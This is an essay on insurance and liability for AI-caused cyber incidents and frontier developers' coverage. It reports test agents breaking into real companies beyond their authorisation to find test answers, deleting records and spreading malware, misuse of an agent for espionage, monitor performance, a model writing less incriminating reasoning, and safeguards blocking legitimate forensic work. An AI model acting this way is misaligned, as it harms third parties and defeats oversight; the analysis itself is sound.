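In the lawsuits over suicide, nobody doubts which chatbot the person used, but its effect is hard to prove. When an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, the logs can usually show what it did, and an insurer is more likely to ask whether anyone intended the break-in. In 2026, frontier models broke into real companies during tests, although no human had told them to attack those companies. In other cases, people deliberately used AI to carry out attacks.

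### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the models, running with reduced safeguards, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also got into four accounts on other services, according to an earlier statement by OpenAI (2026). The break-in didn't raise the agents' scores, because most of them already had the answers they needed. OpenAI calls what the models did "dangerous actions that no human directed".

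Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside investigators and reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which it wrote before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later asked OpenAI, without suing, for the agents' records and for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defenses, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

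OpenAI's own costs are easier to estimate. By early August it had spent 3 million hours of chip time on its investigation. Experts consulted for *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) valued that time at $4 million to $15 million, some of which may have come from the existing research budget. OpenAI also paused some training, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

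A liability policy would pay what OpenAI legally owed Hugging Face. It would not normally pay for delayed research. It also wouldn't usually pay for $100 million of computing power that OpenAI gave as a gesture of goodwill, because most policies exclude payments a policyholder makes without the insurer's consent.

Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations, and Anthropic added a fourth incident in September. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but an outside testing company, Irregular, had left access on by mistake. One model reached several hundred rows of a real company's data and deleted records. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to enter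 a security company's database.

Meta disclosed a similar break-in in August (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). Google said that Gemini had caused no damage and that the company did not regard the behavior as misalignment (Xinhua, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, 2026).

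Irregular said the same fault in its tests caused the Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents. An insurer that covered all three developers could therefore have faced correlated claims from one supplier's mistake, even though the developers compete and build different models.

By the time of its July statement, Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had detected the break-in. If Anthropic had not searched its records, the victims might never have noticed, and without claims their insurers would have learned nothing. The record of such losses depends heavily on whether developers look for them and tell the victims.

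### Break-ins that people ordered

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its programming agent, Claude Code, for espionage. The agent did 80 to 90 percent of the work of attacking about 30 targets in technology, finance, chemicals and government, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic said with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The hackers breached a small number of the targets, according to Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025).

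Here the model did roughly what its users wanted, but a victim may be unable to tell a deliberate intrusion from an accidental one. Hugging Face first described its break-in as the work of an attacker, and suspected that someone had removed a model's safeguards or used a model that had none.

### Whose intention matters

Standard American liability policies exclude injury or damage that the policyholder expected or intended. But a policyholder can insure against harm that someone else intends. A shop can insure against burglary, for example, and fire policies covered arson by strangers.

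Employers often benefit from this rule too. In 2018 the California Supreme Court held that a construction company's liability policy could cover a claim that the company had negligently supervised an employee who deliberately injured a child. The injury could be an accident from the employer's standpoint even though the employee intended it.

Forlini points out that it is unclear whether the law will treat an AI agent as an extension of the company or as something separate. Either way, a break-in that no human wanted looks accidental. If the agent is like an employee, the company didn't share its aim, and if it is a tool, it malfunctioned.

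An insurer would have a better argument if courts treated a model's reasoning as the company's own knowledge. One of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". If a manager had written that, it would be strong evidence of intent. But other agents refused to take part on ethical grounds, so it would be odd to infer a single corporate intention from the agents' messages.

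Anthropic's case is slightly different because the models in its tests were told to attack something, though not a real company. California courts generally don't call a deliberate act an accident just because its result was unwanted, but they may if something unexpected and independent intervened. The mistaken internet connection could qualify. That argument would be weaker for a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Claude took unauthorized actions there after the institute had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

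An insurer might also argue that a developer expected the harm. Many courts accept this argument only if the policyholder knew that harm was practically certain, since a much lower standard would exclude the ordinary carelessness that people buy liability insurance to cover. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, one of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent use the internet without permission. This would help a victim prove negligence, but it falls well short of showing that OpenAI expected an attack on Hugging Face. A developer that ran the same test today, with the same weaknesses, would find it harder to argue that it didn't expect the harm.

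### Attacks backed by a state

Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude some state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. They must at least exclude attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function or its security capabilities. They may exclude more, but a policy can still cover ordinary espionage against a company.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, and believed that about 75 percent were linked to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. On that estimate, an insurance policy that excluded every state-linked attack would cover only about a quarter of these incidents.

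An insurer generally has to prove that an exclusion applies, which is difficult when nobody knows who attacked. A developer's logs could make this easier to prove. Anthropic publicly blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which may have given victims' insurers evidence for refusing claims. The OpenAI incident doesn't raise this problem because a private company was running a test.

### Three policyholders, three answers

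| Policyholder | An AI agent breaks in unprompted | Someone uses AI to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Accidental, but a policy that requires malice could cause a dispute | Accidental for the victim; a state-backed exclusion may apply |
| Deployer whose agent did it | Accidental if the company neither intended nor expected it | Excluded if the company ordered it; accidental if an outsider hijacked the agent |
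| Developer of the model | Accidental, though the developer may share liability | Accidental unless the developer meant to help; it may owe nothing |

Victims usually have the simplest claim, because most cyber policies cover unauthorized access whatever the intruder's motive. But some policies refer to malicious acts. Delangue said Hugging Face saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). If a policy required malice, the insurer could try to cite such a statement to deny its own customer's claim.

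Whether an insurer pays a deployer's claim can depend on how the policy defines "employee" and "user". Suppose a business asks an agent to collect suppliers' prices, and the agent breaks into a supplier's database to get them. A policy that covers only the wrongful acts of employees may not pay, because insurers commonly define an employee as a human being. If the policy covers acts of a "user", the business could point out that the agent was working through a staff member's account, but the insurer could reply that the staff member never asked for a break-in. A business that relies on agents would be better protected by a policy that explicitly covers losses from the agents' unauthorized acts.

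When a criminal uses a developer's model, the crime is an accident from the developer's standpoint, so the rule on intent does not affect the developer's cover. But a criminal's deliberate act can break the chain of causation, as suicide traditionally did. If the developer then owes the victim nothing, the developer's insurer has little reason to demand better safeguards against misuse, even though the insurer could cover misuse.

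AI exclusions could override all of this. According to Insurance Journal, the three standard exclusions each define generative AI. An agent acts by generating commands and code, so a break-in by one could fall within such a definition, even though the term "generative AI" suggests text and pictures. These exclusions attach to general liability policies, which already exclude most data losses.

W. R. Berkley's wider exclusion for directors' policies may matter more, because the wording quoted earlier isn't limited to the policyholder's own use of AI. If shareholders sued the directors of a hacked company, the insurer might refuse to pay because the hackers had used AI. As more hackers use AI, such exclusions could remove cover that insurers have sold for years.

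### Whether deliberate misuse is uninsurable

Insurers routinely cover burglary, car theft and theft by employees. All of these are deliberate, but across thousands of customers their frequency usually changes slowly. Suppose an insurer expects n claims in a year, and v is the standard deviation of the true claim rate as a share of the insurer's estimate. If the claims are otherwise independent, the spread in the number of claims, as a share of the average, is

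√(1/n + v²)

Pooling shrinks the first term, which comes from chance, but not the second, which comes from misjudging the rate. With 200 expected claims, the spread is about 9 percent if v is 5 percent, which might suit burglary, and about 50 percent if v is 50 percent. A hundred times as many customers would reduce the 9 percent spread to about 5 percent and leave the 50 percent spread almost unchanged.

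A criminal's intent doesn't by itself make a loss uninsurable, but a sudden change in the number of attacks can make the loss very hard to price. An insurer can respond with a higher safety margin, lower coverage limits and short policies that let it change the price quickly.

British figures suggest how quickly the rate of serious attacks can change. In 2025 the number of nationally significant attacks doubled in a year, while requests for the National Cyber Security Centre's help stayed level, according to Out-Law News' *UK cyber watchdog sounds preparation warning after sharp rise in significant attacks*. The agency then handled a fairly steady four such incidents a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). An insurer might reasonably have taken that weekly figure as a stable rate.

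The situation looked less stable by November. On November 3, the NCSC's chief executive warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the coming months, although experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). On December 1, after two AI models solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026).

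It seems well established that attackers are using AI more, since organizations in several sectors have reported such incidents. The number of additional attacks AI has caused is much less certain, because the rise since September is in attacks that use AI, and some of those hackers may have switched from other tools. The NCSC also says that the weaknesses they exploit are not new and that their tools give typical attackers no new capability. So far, AI seems mainly to make familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

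The evidence is better in individual cases where a developer has logs. Hugging Face could tell from more than 17,000 recorded events that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but it learned which models were responsible only when OpenAI came forward. Hackers who run a model on their own machines leave no logs with a developer.

An insurer can set next year's price without knowing how much of the rise AI caused, as long as it can judge whether the rise will continue. If attackers are still using old weaknesses, the price of cover may become outdated sooner than the safeguards that cyber insurers already ask for.

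### What an insurer could ask of a developer

A developer that runs its model on its own servers has considerable control over misuse. Its insurer could ask for monitoring, checks on who gets access, and protection against theft of the model.

After the 2026 incidents, OpenAI found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. When Anthropic tested several monitors on its own incidents, those that block actions as they happen worked reliably, but another kind would have missed the most serious incident. Both companies ran these tests with hindsight, so an insurer should expect somewhat worse results on the next incident. It could still require more than one kind of monitor and ask to see how each performs on past cases.

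According to the NCSC, some attackers buy access to models from illegal resellers. Access checks would address this problem. An insurer could ask a developer to verify customers who want help with sensitive security work and to look for accounts that many unrelated people seem to be using.

Verification can help defenders too. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the break-in with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a program that gives trusted security teams fuller access.

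A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, need protection from theft because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's monitoring or access checks. An insurer could have an auditor establish where the copies are and who can open them. Weil argues that theft security, containment and monitoring reduce both insurable losses and uninsurable catastrophes. That is plausible for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, because a model that escapes a test to cheat must get past many of the same barriers as one that escapes to do serious harm.

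### Why published weights remove most of this control

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The developer then has no logs of what most users do and no accounts to close. Users can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and guarding the weights against theft becomes pointless.

An insurer's influence therefore comes mostly before release. Weil suggests that a decision to publish a model's weights should trigger a new assessment by the insurer. That assessment would be hard because it would have to account for what strangers might do with modified copies for years, while liability policies usually last one year. The insurer could later decline to renew the policy, but that would not withdraw the copies already released. Government testing may not fill the gap. Reuters reported that the White House told developers its planned voluntary tests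 would not apply to models with published weights.

Published weights have benefits that an insurer's premium might not reflect. After commercial models refused to help, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, to investigate its break-in. It ran the model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the attack logs from leaving the company. A premium high enough to discourage publication could deprive defenders of such tools, while attackers would still have the models already available.

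OpenAI expects other developers' models, including published ones, to soon match the abilities of the models that broke into Hugging Face. A developer's insurer can do little about attacks that use published models, but the insurers of potential victims can still require customers to fix the familiar weaknesses that most of these attacks exploit.

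## How much cover OpenAI and Anthropic can buy, and insurers' leverage over them

An insurer can ask a frontier developer for better monitoring or tighter control of its model weights, but a developer that can do without the insurance can refuse. OpenAI seems to have far less cover than it might need, so insurers would pay for only a small part of a disaster, and they have little power over the company beforehand.

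### What the two companies have

In October 2025 OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the true amount was much lower, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. All the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI might face. OpenAI may have bought more since then. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, said that insurers in general "don't yet have enough capacity" for companies that supply models, meaning that they can't or won't yet take on enough of the risk.

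Trout describes the policies a developer is likely to hold. One kind pays when a negligently built product gives a customer wrong information or faulty code. Another, general liability insurance, may pay if an AI agent built into a physical product injures someone. He thinks existing policies would cover most of the small AI losses so far. But they almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. If a model helped someone shut down a power grid, its developer might collect nothing, whatever its policy limit.

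The total limit can also overstate the cover for a single fault, because policies usually have a lower limit for each claim. Suppose a developer has $300 million of cover in total but only $50 million per claim. If 10,000 people sue over one fault and the policy treats their lawsuits as a single claim, the insurer owes at most $50 million.

Less is known about Anthropic's coverage limits, but its $1.5 billion copyright settlement exceeded what its insurers would pay. CSIS says the money comes from the company's balance sheet, while Semafor, citing the Financial Times, reported that only some of it would come from Anthropic's own funds, so insurers probably paid part of it.

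Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its initial public offering, on October 26. In it, Anthropic told investors that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its statement that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list many dangers in a prospectus because investors can sue over omissions, so these warnings are little evidence of how likely a disaster is. The insurance warning does fit what Kalinich said a year earlier.

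### Why insurers stop so low

Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover one company for about $20 billion at most. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, seem to be in the low billions, and a few companies hold several of them. OpenAI's reported coverage limit is 1.5 percent of Trout's estimate.

American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, which is what they own beyond what they owe. That surplus already backs policies whose limits Trout puts at $30 trillion to $45 trillion in total, or $27 to $41 of cover for every dollar of surplus. This is safe only because very few policies pay out in full in the same year.

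At that ratio, $300 million of ordinary cover ties up $7 million to $11 million of surplus. An insurer that expected a developer's claim to arrive together with many others might want to hold the full $300 million in surplus, which could otherwise support roughly $8 billion to $12 billion of ordinary cover. LawAI, a legal research institute, says that volatile losses generally force insurers to hold more capital, which is scarce.

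A fault in a developer's model would also affect the developer's customers, so an insurer that covers both could easily face their claims at the same time. Suppose an insurer has a $30 million share of OpenAI's policy and also insures 20,000 businesses that use OpenAI's models. If a fault leads 1 percent of those businesses to claim $250,000 each, the insurer owes them $50 million, and its share of OpenAI's own claim brings the total to $80 million. The insurer can avoid the $30 million by declining to cover OpenAI, but the $50 million is harder to avoid because it may not know which of its customers use the model.

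Reinsurance helps less than usual because a reinsurer covers many insurers, and they would all file claims at once. CSIS compares this risk to terrorism or a pandemic and says no insurer has yet priced it credibly.

One developer can also face many claims at once. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay another party's losses without a limit. If Anthropic had promised to cover 1,000 customers for copyright claims and a court ruling cost each of them $2 million, it would owe $2 billion. No insurer is likely to sell unlimited cover for such promises.

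### How the limits compare with possible losses

| Loss or limit | Size | Multiple of $300 million |
|---|---|---|
| 33 chatbot lawsuits at an invented $10 million each | $330 million | 1.1 |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | 5 |
| Insured losses from the NotPetya cyberattack | About $3 billion | 10 |
| Trout's estimate of the most insurers could cover | About $20 billion | 67 |
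| Coalition's once-in-250-years cyber event | $30 billion | 100 |

OpenAI already faces lawsuits like those in the first row, and they could exhaust its reported cover even without a catastrophe. The cyber losses are less direct comparisons, because even if a model helped the attackers, its developer might owe only part of the damage, or none.

Trout's $20 billion is also an estimate for one company. If five developers each had that much cover, insurers would have promised them $100 billion, about 9 percent of the American industry's surplus. Insurers could not treat the five developers' risks as unrelated, because in 2026 one testing company's mistake contributed to break-ins by three developers' models. If several developers bought cover, the practical limit for each would therefore probably be well below $20 billion.

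Insurers might offer more cover if they could better estimate how large losses could be. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes that the US government give insurers detailed AI disaster scenarios and ask what each would cost them. A federal terrorism insurance program already does this with scenarios such as a bomb in a shipping container that destroys much of a port. The answers would show how much insurers could owe in total after one event, but would be less useful for estimating how likely that event is, which insurers also need to know to set a price.

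### What a discount is worth to OpenAI

If insurers charged OpenAI 6 to 10 percent of its $300 million limit each year, the premium would be $18 million to $30 million. That rate is well above the 2 to 3 percent that Trout assumes for American property and casualty insurance on average, but an insurer that had to set aside the whole $300 million might charge that much just for tying up the money. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion in late November 2026, so the premium would be about 0.04 to 0.06 percent of revenue.

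Suppose the insurer offers a 30 percent discount if OpenAI spends an extra week testing each major model before release. At the higher premium, the discount is worth $9 million a year. OpenAI takes in about $960 million a week, so if a single delay cost it 1 percent of one week's revenue, it would lose more than it saved.

Anthropic's position is similar. Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), and the same premium would be about 0.03 to 0.04 percent of revenue at that rate. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic told investors it might delay or withhold a model for more safety testing, which could hurt its competitive position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI,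 and a company that believes this won't slow down for a few million dollars.

A much larger policy would give insurers more leverage. If OpenAI could buy $20 billion of cover at the same rates, it would pay $1.2 billion to $2 billion a year, and a 30 percent discount could be worth up to $600 million. That might well pay for some delays and a lot of security work. But insurers keep limits low because losses are correlated, and this also keeps their influence through pricing small.

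### Who could make a developer buy cover

Insurers can have power over a company even when premiums are trivial, if the company can't operate without a policy. For example, nearly all major oil ports refuse ships that lack insurance for spills and collisions, according to CSIS. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut tankers carrying Iranian oil off from this insurance, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

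Business customers have some of the same power over AI developers. According to Trout, developers practically need general liability and cyber policies to sell to large companies. But a customer may be satisfied with proof of, say, $10 million of cover, which a developer can buy without letting an insurer examine its most dangerous models. Customers that accept developers' caps on liability are also unlikely to insist on more cover.

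Lenders might also require AI companies to buy insurance, as they already do with most American home buyers. A nineteenth-century mill owner with most of his wealth in one building, and perhaps a loan against it, had good reason to satisfy his fire insurer. A lender financing an AI data center has a similar interest in seeing the building insured. But property insurance on a data center covers hazards such as fires and storms, so the insurer has no particular reason to ask what the models inside can do.

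Outside shareholders will find it difficult to make Anthropic buy more insurance. Under the structure described in its prospectus, a company controlled by the founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the directors. The trust could press for more insurance, but it could also press for safer models directly.

Anthropic's directors may need insurers more than the company does, because shareholders can sue them personally. Sellers reports that the cost of insuring Anthropic's directors and officers is rising. An insurer that sells this cover has a strong interest in whether Anthropic tells its investors the truth. It has a weaker interest in preventing harm to the public, because that harm affects the insurer mainly if shareholders sue afterward.

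Laws that require cover, as for nuclear plants, would give insurers much more power, and several proposals for frontier developers would do this.

### Paying from their own funds

Without such a law, a rich developer can pay its own losses. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its November share sale, which raised another $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026) puts the company's value at $1.5 trillion.

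In 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, Trout thought a sudden $20 billion liability could bankrupt most AI start-ups, though perhaps not Anthropic, which might be able to raise more money. Such a liability would now equal about 15 percent of the cash Anthropic had before the share sale. But much of that money has other uses, as Rijo reports that the company has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power. A disaster could also drive away customers and investors just as the claims arrived, so Anthropic might fail under a liability smaller than its cash.

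A developer could also set up a captive, an insurance company it owns that insures it. If it paid the captive $30 million a year and made no claims for ten years, the group would still have the $300 million, plus interest, whereas a commercial insurer would have kept the premiums. But if a large claim came in the second year, the parent company would have to pay whatever the captive couldn't. A captive's manager who wanted a new model delayed would have to demand it from his own employer. However, a captive can buy reinsurance against its worst losses, and the reinsurer could set conditions.

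AI companies' best-documented use of captives is to insure buildings. *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* (Naik, 2026) describes how captives, long associated with mining and oil, are changing the market for physical risks. *AI Data Centers Are Too Big to Insure* (International Business Times, 2026) suggests that the largest cloud companies may start to bypass ordinary insurers entirely. If they are willing to do this for fires and storms, which insurers understand well, they will probably be at least as willing to do it for harm caused by models.

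Self-insurance isn't necessarily bad for safety. A company that pays its own losses has no insurer to rely on, so insurance can't make it careless, and Anthropic had to pay much of its copyright settlement itself. Self-insurance works less well for losses that are larger than the company could pay, or that courts wouldn't make it pay. Trout doubts that even these losses are the main problem. He thinks Sam Altman or Elon Musk wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, because the race for market share matters more to them.

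### The case for insuring only a few developers

Trout nevertheless thinks insurers could do a lot to make frontier AI safer. He thinks the best arrangement would be one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, that covered a few major developers for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude.

He argues in part that a large policy can pay for serious inspection. If an insurer spent half of a $30 million annual premium on inspection, as boiler insurers did with their premiums, it would have $15 million a year. That would pay for 30 full-time experts, at $500,000 each, to study one developer much as nuclear insurers' engineers study reactors.

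A specialist insurer could also carry lessons from one developer to another. If it had insured all the developers whose models broke out of tests in 2026, it could have told the other developers to check their network settings as soon as it heard about the first case. If it were the only seller, it could also fund safety research without a rival using the results to undercut it.

However, an insurer specializing in frontier developers would have too few customers to rely on averages. The average loss across five unrelated policies varies 0.45 times as much as the loss on a single policy, compared with 0.01 times for 10,000 policies. The insurer would therefore need a great deal of capital or government backing. Each developer would also supply about a fifth of its income, so it might hesitate to offend any of them. It would probably understand the developers better than any other outsider,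 but they could ignore its advice if they were free to leave.

### Smaller businesses that use AI

Insurers have much more leverage over a small deployer. An accounting firm with $2 million in revenue might pay $20,000 a year for professional liability cover. That is 1 percent of its revenue, about 17 to 28 times the share in the OpenAI example. An uninsured $1 million claim could close the firm, which has no investors to rescue it. CSIS argues that for many businesses, losing insurance for an activity is much like a legal ban. This is plausible for the accounting firm, but less so for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have grown very quickly with far less cover than they might need.

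The accounting firm's insurer could therefore insist that a person check every figure the AI produces. It would have a harder time finding out whether anyone does, because a $20,000 premium won't pay for frequent visits. Insurers have more power over small deployers but can afford to learn much less about each one.

Insurers of deployers could also put pressure on developers. If they refused to cover certain uses of models with weak safeguards, and this put 2 percent of OpenAI's revenue at risk, OpenAI would stand to lose $1 billion a year, more than 100 times the $9 million discount. A small discount for deployers would probably not put this much pressure on OpenAI, since few businesses would give up a better model to save a few hundred dollars on insurance. Insurers would also need good evidence that one model leads to fewer claims than another.

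## Proposals to make frontier developers carry insurance

Insurers have little power over OpenAI and Anthropic because both companies can operate with far less insurance than they might need. A law could change that by requiring frontier developers to buy it. The main proposals differ on which harms the insurance should cover, who should sell it, and how much work to leave to public regulators.

### A narrow requirement for catastrophes

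Trout doubts that a mutual or specialized insurer for frontier developers will form by itself. He therefore wants a law that makes a few major developers insure against catastrophes and encourages them to set up such an insurer. The law would bar pure captives, so no developer could insure itself. His employer, AIUC, might gain from such a law, although he would prefer a mutual, which the developers would own.

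Trout rejects a "broad, shallow and permissive" mandate. A law that required $50 million of cover for any harm and accepted any insurer would fit that description. A rich developer could meet it through a captive insurer, and no outsider would inspect its models. Trout also sees less to gain from insuring routine harms, because customers and lawsuits already give developers some reason to prevent them.

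Nuclear power is the closest precedent for this plan. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has also called for compulsory liability insurance on the nuclear model, according to CSIS. The plan doesn't need frequent losses, but it assumes that experts can tell a careful developer from a careless one by inspection. The law would give the insurer leverage over developers. It could also simplify liability. Trout finds that insurers reduce accidents best when victims need not prove carelessness or when one company is solely responsible. A victim would still have to show that the model caused the harm.

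Suppose five developers formed a mutual and shared losses equally. If one had a $2 billion accident, each of the five would pay $400 million. In the fire mutual with 110 members, an average member paid less than 1 percent of the payout for his own fire. A developer in a small mutual would therefore have a much stronger reason to be careful than those members had, and the other developers would have a reason to watch it.

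If frontier developers formed a group to inspect its members, those members would be rivals. American electric utilities mostly served separate regions when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, so they lost little by showing one another how they ran their plants. OpenAI would be reluctant to show an unreleased model to inspectors who answered partly to Anthropic and Google. An independent staff bound to secrecy would help, but the members would still have to agree on how strict to be, and they might prefer rules that kept out new competitors.

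At the rates assumed earlier for OpenAI, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. A 30 percent discount would save up to $60 million, or about 6 percent of one week's revenue. The insurer's power to refuse cover would matter more than the discount, because a developer could not legally operate without insurance.

### Insurers in place of paid auditors

Most plans for private oversight would let developers choose and pay their auditors. Weil, a law professor, objects that an auditor who fails a model may lose the client. He would require developers to carry liability insurance and have the insurers check the models, since an insurer that passes a dangerous model must pay for the harm. Insurers could hire the same experts that auditors would.

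Weil accepts that insurers have no long record of AI losses on which to base prices. Under the proposal, they would set prices from what they can observe in advance, such as training compute, safety test results and how widely the developer deploys the model. They would charge more for models that are hard to evaluate, giving developers a reason to be open. Each policy would cover the whole company for a year, but a major new training run would lead to a fresh assessment.

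A developer can shop for a lenient insurer as well as a lenient auditor. Cyber insurers kept their inspections light for fear of losing customers, even though their own money was at stake. An insurer that misjudges the risk of a rare disaster could collect premiums for decades before finding out, whereas it would discover mistakes about ordinary break-ins fairly soon. The single insurer Trout proposes would avoid this competition, but no rival could undercut it if it became lazy or overcharged.

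Weil also argues that governments could oversee insurers without AI expertise, because they would only have to set a minimum amount of cover and check the insurers' finances. This seems too optimistic, since checking an insurer's finances requires judging whether the risks it covers are related. Suppose one insurer sells $2 billion policies to five developers. If their risks are unrelated, $4 billion might be enough capital, but if one fault could affect them all, the insurer may need the full $10 billion. A regulator that could not tell which was the case would have to demand $10 billion, which would be safe but would make the cover expensive.

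### Whether ordinary precautions prevent catastrophes

Weil concedes that extreme risks would barely affect the premium, because an insurer can't lose more than it has. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, which is 8,000 times a $2 billion policy. But he argues that containment, monitoring and security against theft also make catastrophes less likely.

The break-in at Hugging Face supports his argument, because a model trying to sabotage a power grid would have to get past many of the barriers that failed there. Stronger barriers might not stop a much more capable model, but they would be better than nothing.

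Help with biological weapons is an example against him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two precautions each cost $3 million a year:

| Precaution | Effect | Expected saving to society | Saving to an insurer with a $2 billion limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better network security | Cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million break-in from 10% to 5% | $5 million | $5 million |
| Screening for weapons requests | Cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 | $500 million | $1 million |

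The insurer would pay for the network security but not for the screening, although the screening is worth 100 times as much to society. Network security would do little to stop a paying customer from asking a model how to make a pathogen. With a $20 billion policy limit, the screening would save the insurer $10 million, enough to justify its cost. This is a strong argument for high limits, but few insurers can offer them.

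A change can reduce ordinary losses while making a disaster harder to detect. OpenAI's Astra attacked surrounding systems far less often in tests than its predecessor, but it was also less likely to write down incriminating reasoning. An insurer that counted only attacks would see an improvement. Weil's claim is therefore fairly convincing for containment and theft, but much weaker for deliberate misuse and for models that hide what they are doing. He would keep some public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect.

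### Damages for disasters that nearly happened

Weil would also have courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a developer's carelessness nearly causes a catastrophe. The developer could never pay for an actual catastrophe, so the award would make it pay for the risk it took.

Let p be the yearly chance of the catastrophe, H the harm it would do, and q the yearly chance of a near miss that leads to a successful lawsuit. The expected harm is p × H, and the expected punitive payment is q times the award D. Setting them equal gives

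D = p × H / q

If p is 1 in 10,000, H is $1 trillion and q is 1 in 20, the award should be $2 billion. If p is really 1 in 1,000, it should be $20 billion. So a court would need the same estimate of a very rare event's probability that insurers have trouble making.

Constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards much larger than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, a $2 billion award would be 200 times the compensation. California also forbids insurers to pay punitive damages, so such awards there would give the developer a reason to be careful but its insurer no reason to inspect.

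Large awards could also discourage developers from looking for near misses. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching its own records. If billions of dollars had been at stake, its lawyers might have advised against the search. A court could reduce the award against a developer that reported promptly, or a law could make reporting compulsory.

### Layers of cover and a federal backstop

CSIS wants Congress to prepare three layers of cover, modeled on nuclear power, for losses too large for any insurer. Each developer would have its own insurance, the industry would share the next part of the loss, and the federal government would pay above that. CSIS takes rough figures from Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, who suggested about $500 million for the first layer and a shared pool in the low tens of billions. Stetler had also proposed three layers in April 2025. Weil supports making every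 frontier developer pay a share of the losses from any catastrophe that one of them causes.

A $20 billion pool divided among five developers would cost each $4 billion, about 25 times what a nuclear operator can owe per reactor. OpenAI or Anthropic might be able to pay that in an ordinary year. But after an AI catastrophe, governments might restrict all frontier models and investors might abandon the industry, so all five developers could be short of money at once. By contrast, nuclear operators could mostly keep selling electricity after Three Mile Island.

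CSIS proposes collecting data on incidents before setting the size of the backstop. It also wants the law to define in advance which model failures count, how large the losses must be, and who certifies them. Otherwise, the program could face years of litigation, as Merck and its insurers did over the war exclusion.

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, the insurance scholars Sharkey and Abraham predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They expect dedicated AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did. Abraham is also a leading skeptic of regulation by insurance. The two views are compatible because an insurance market can grow without improving safety.

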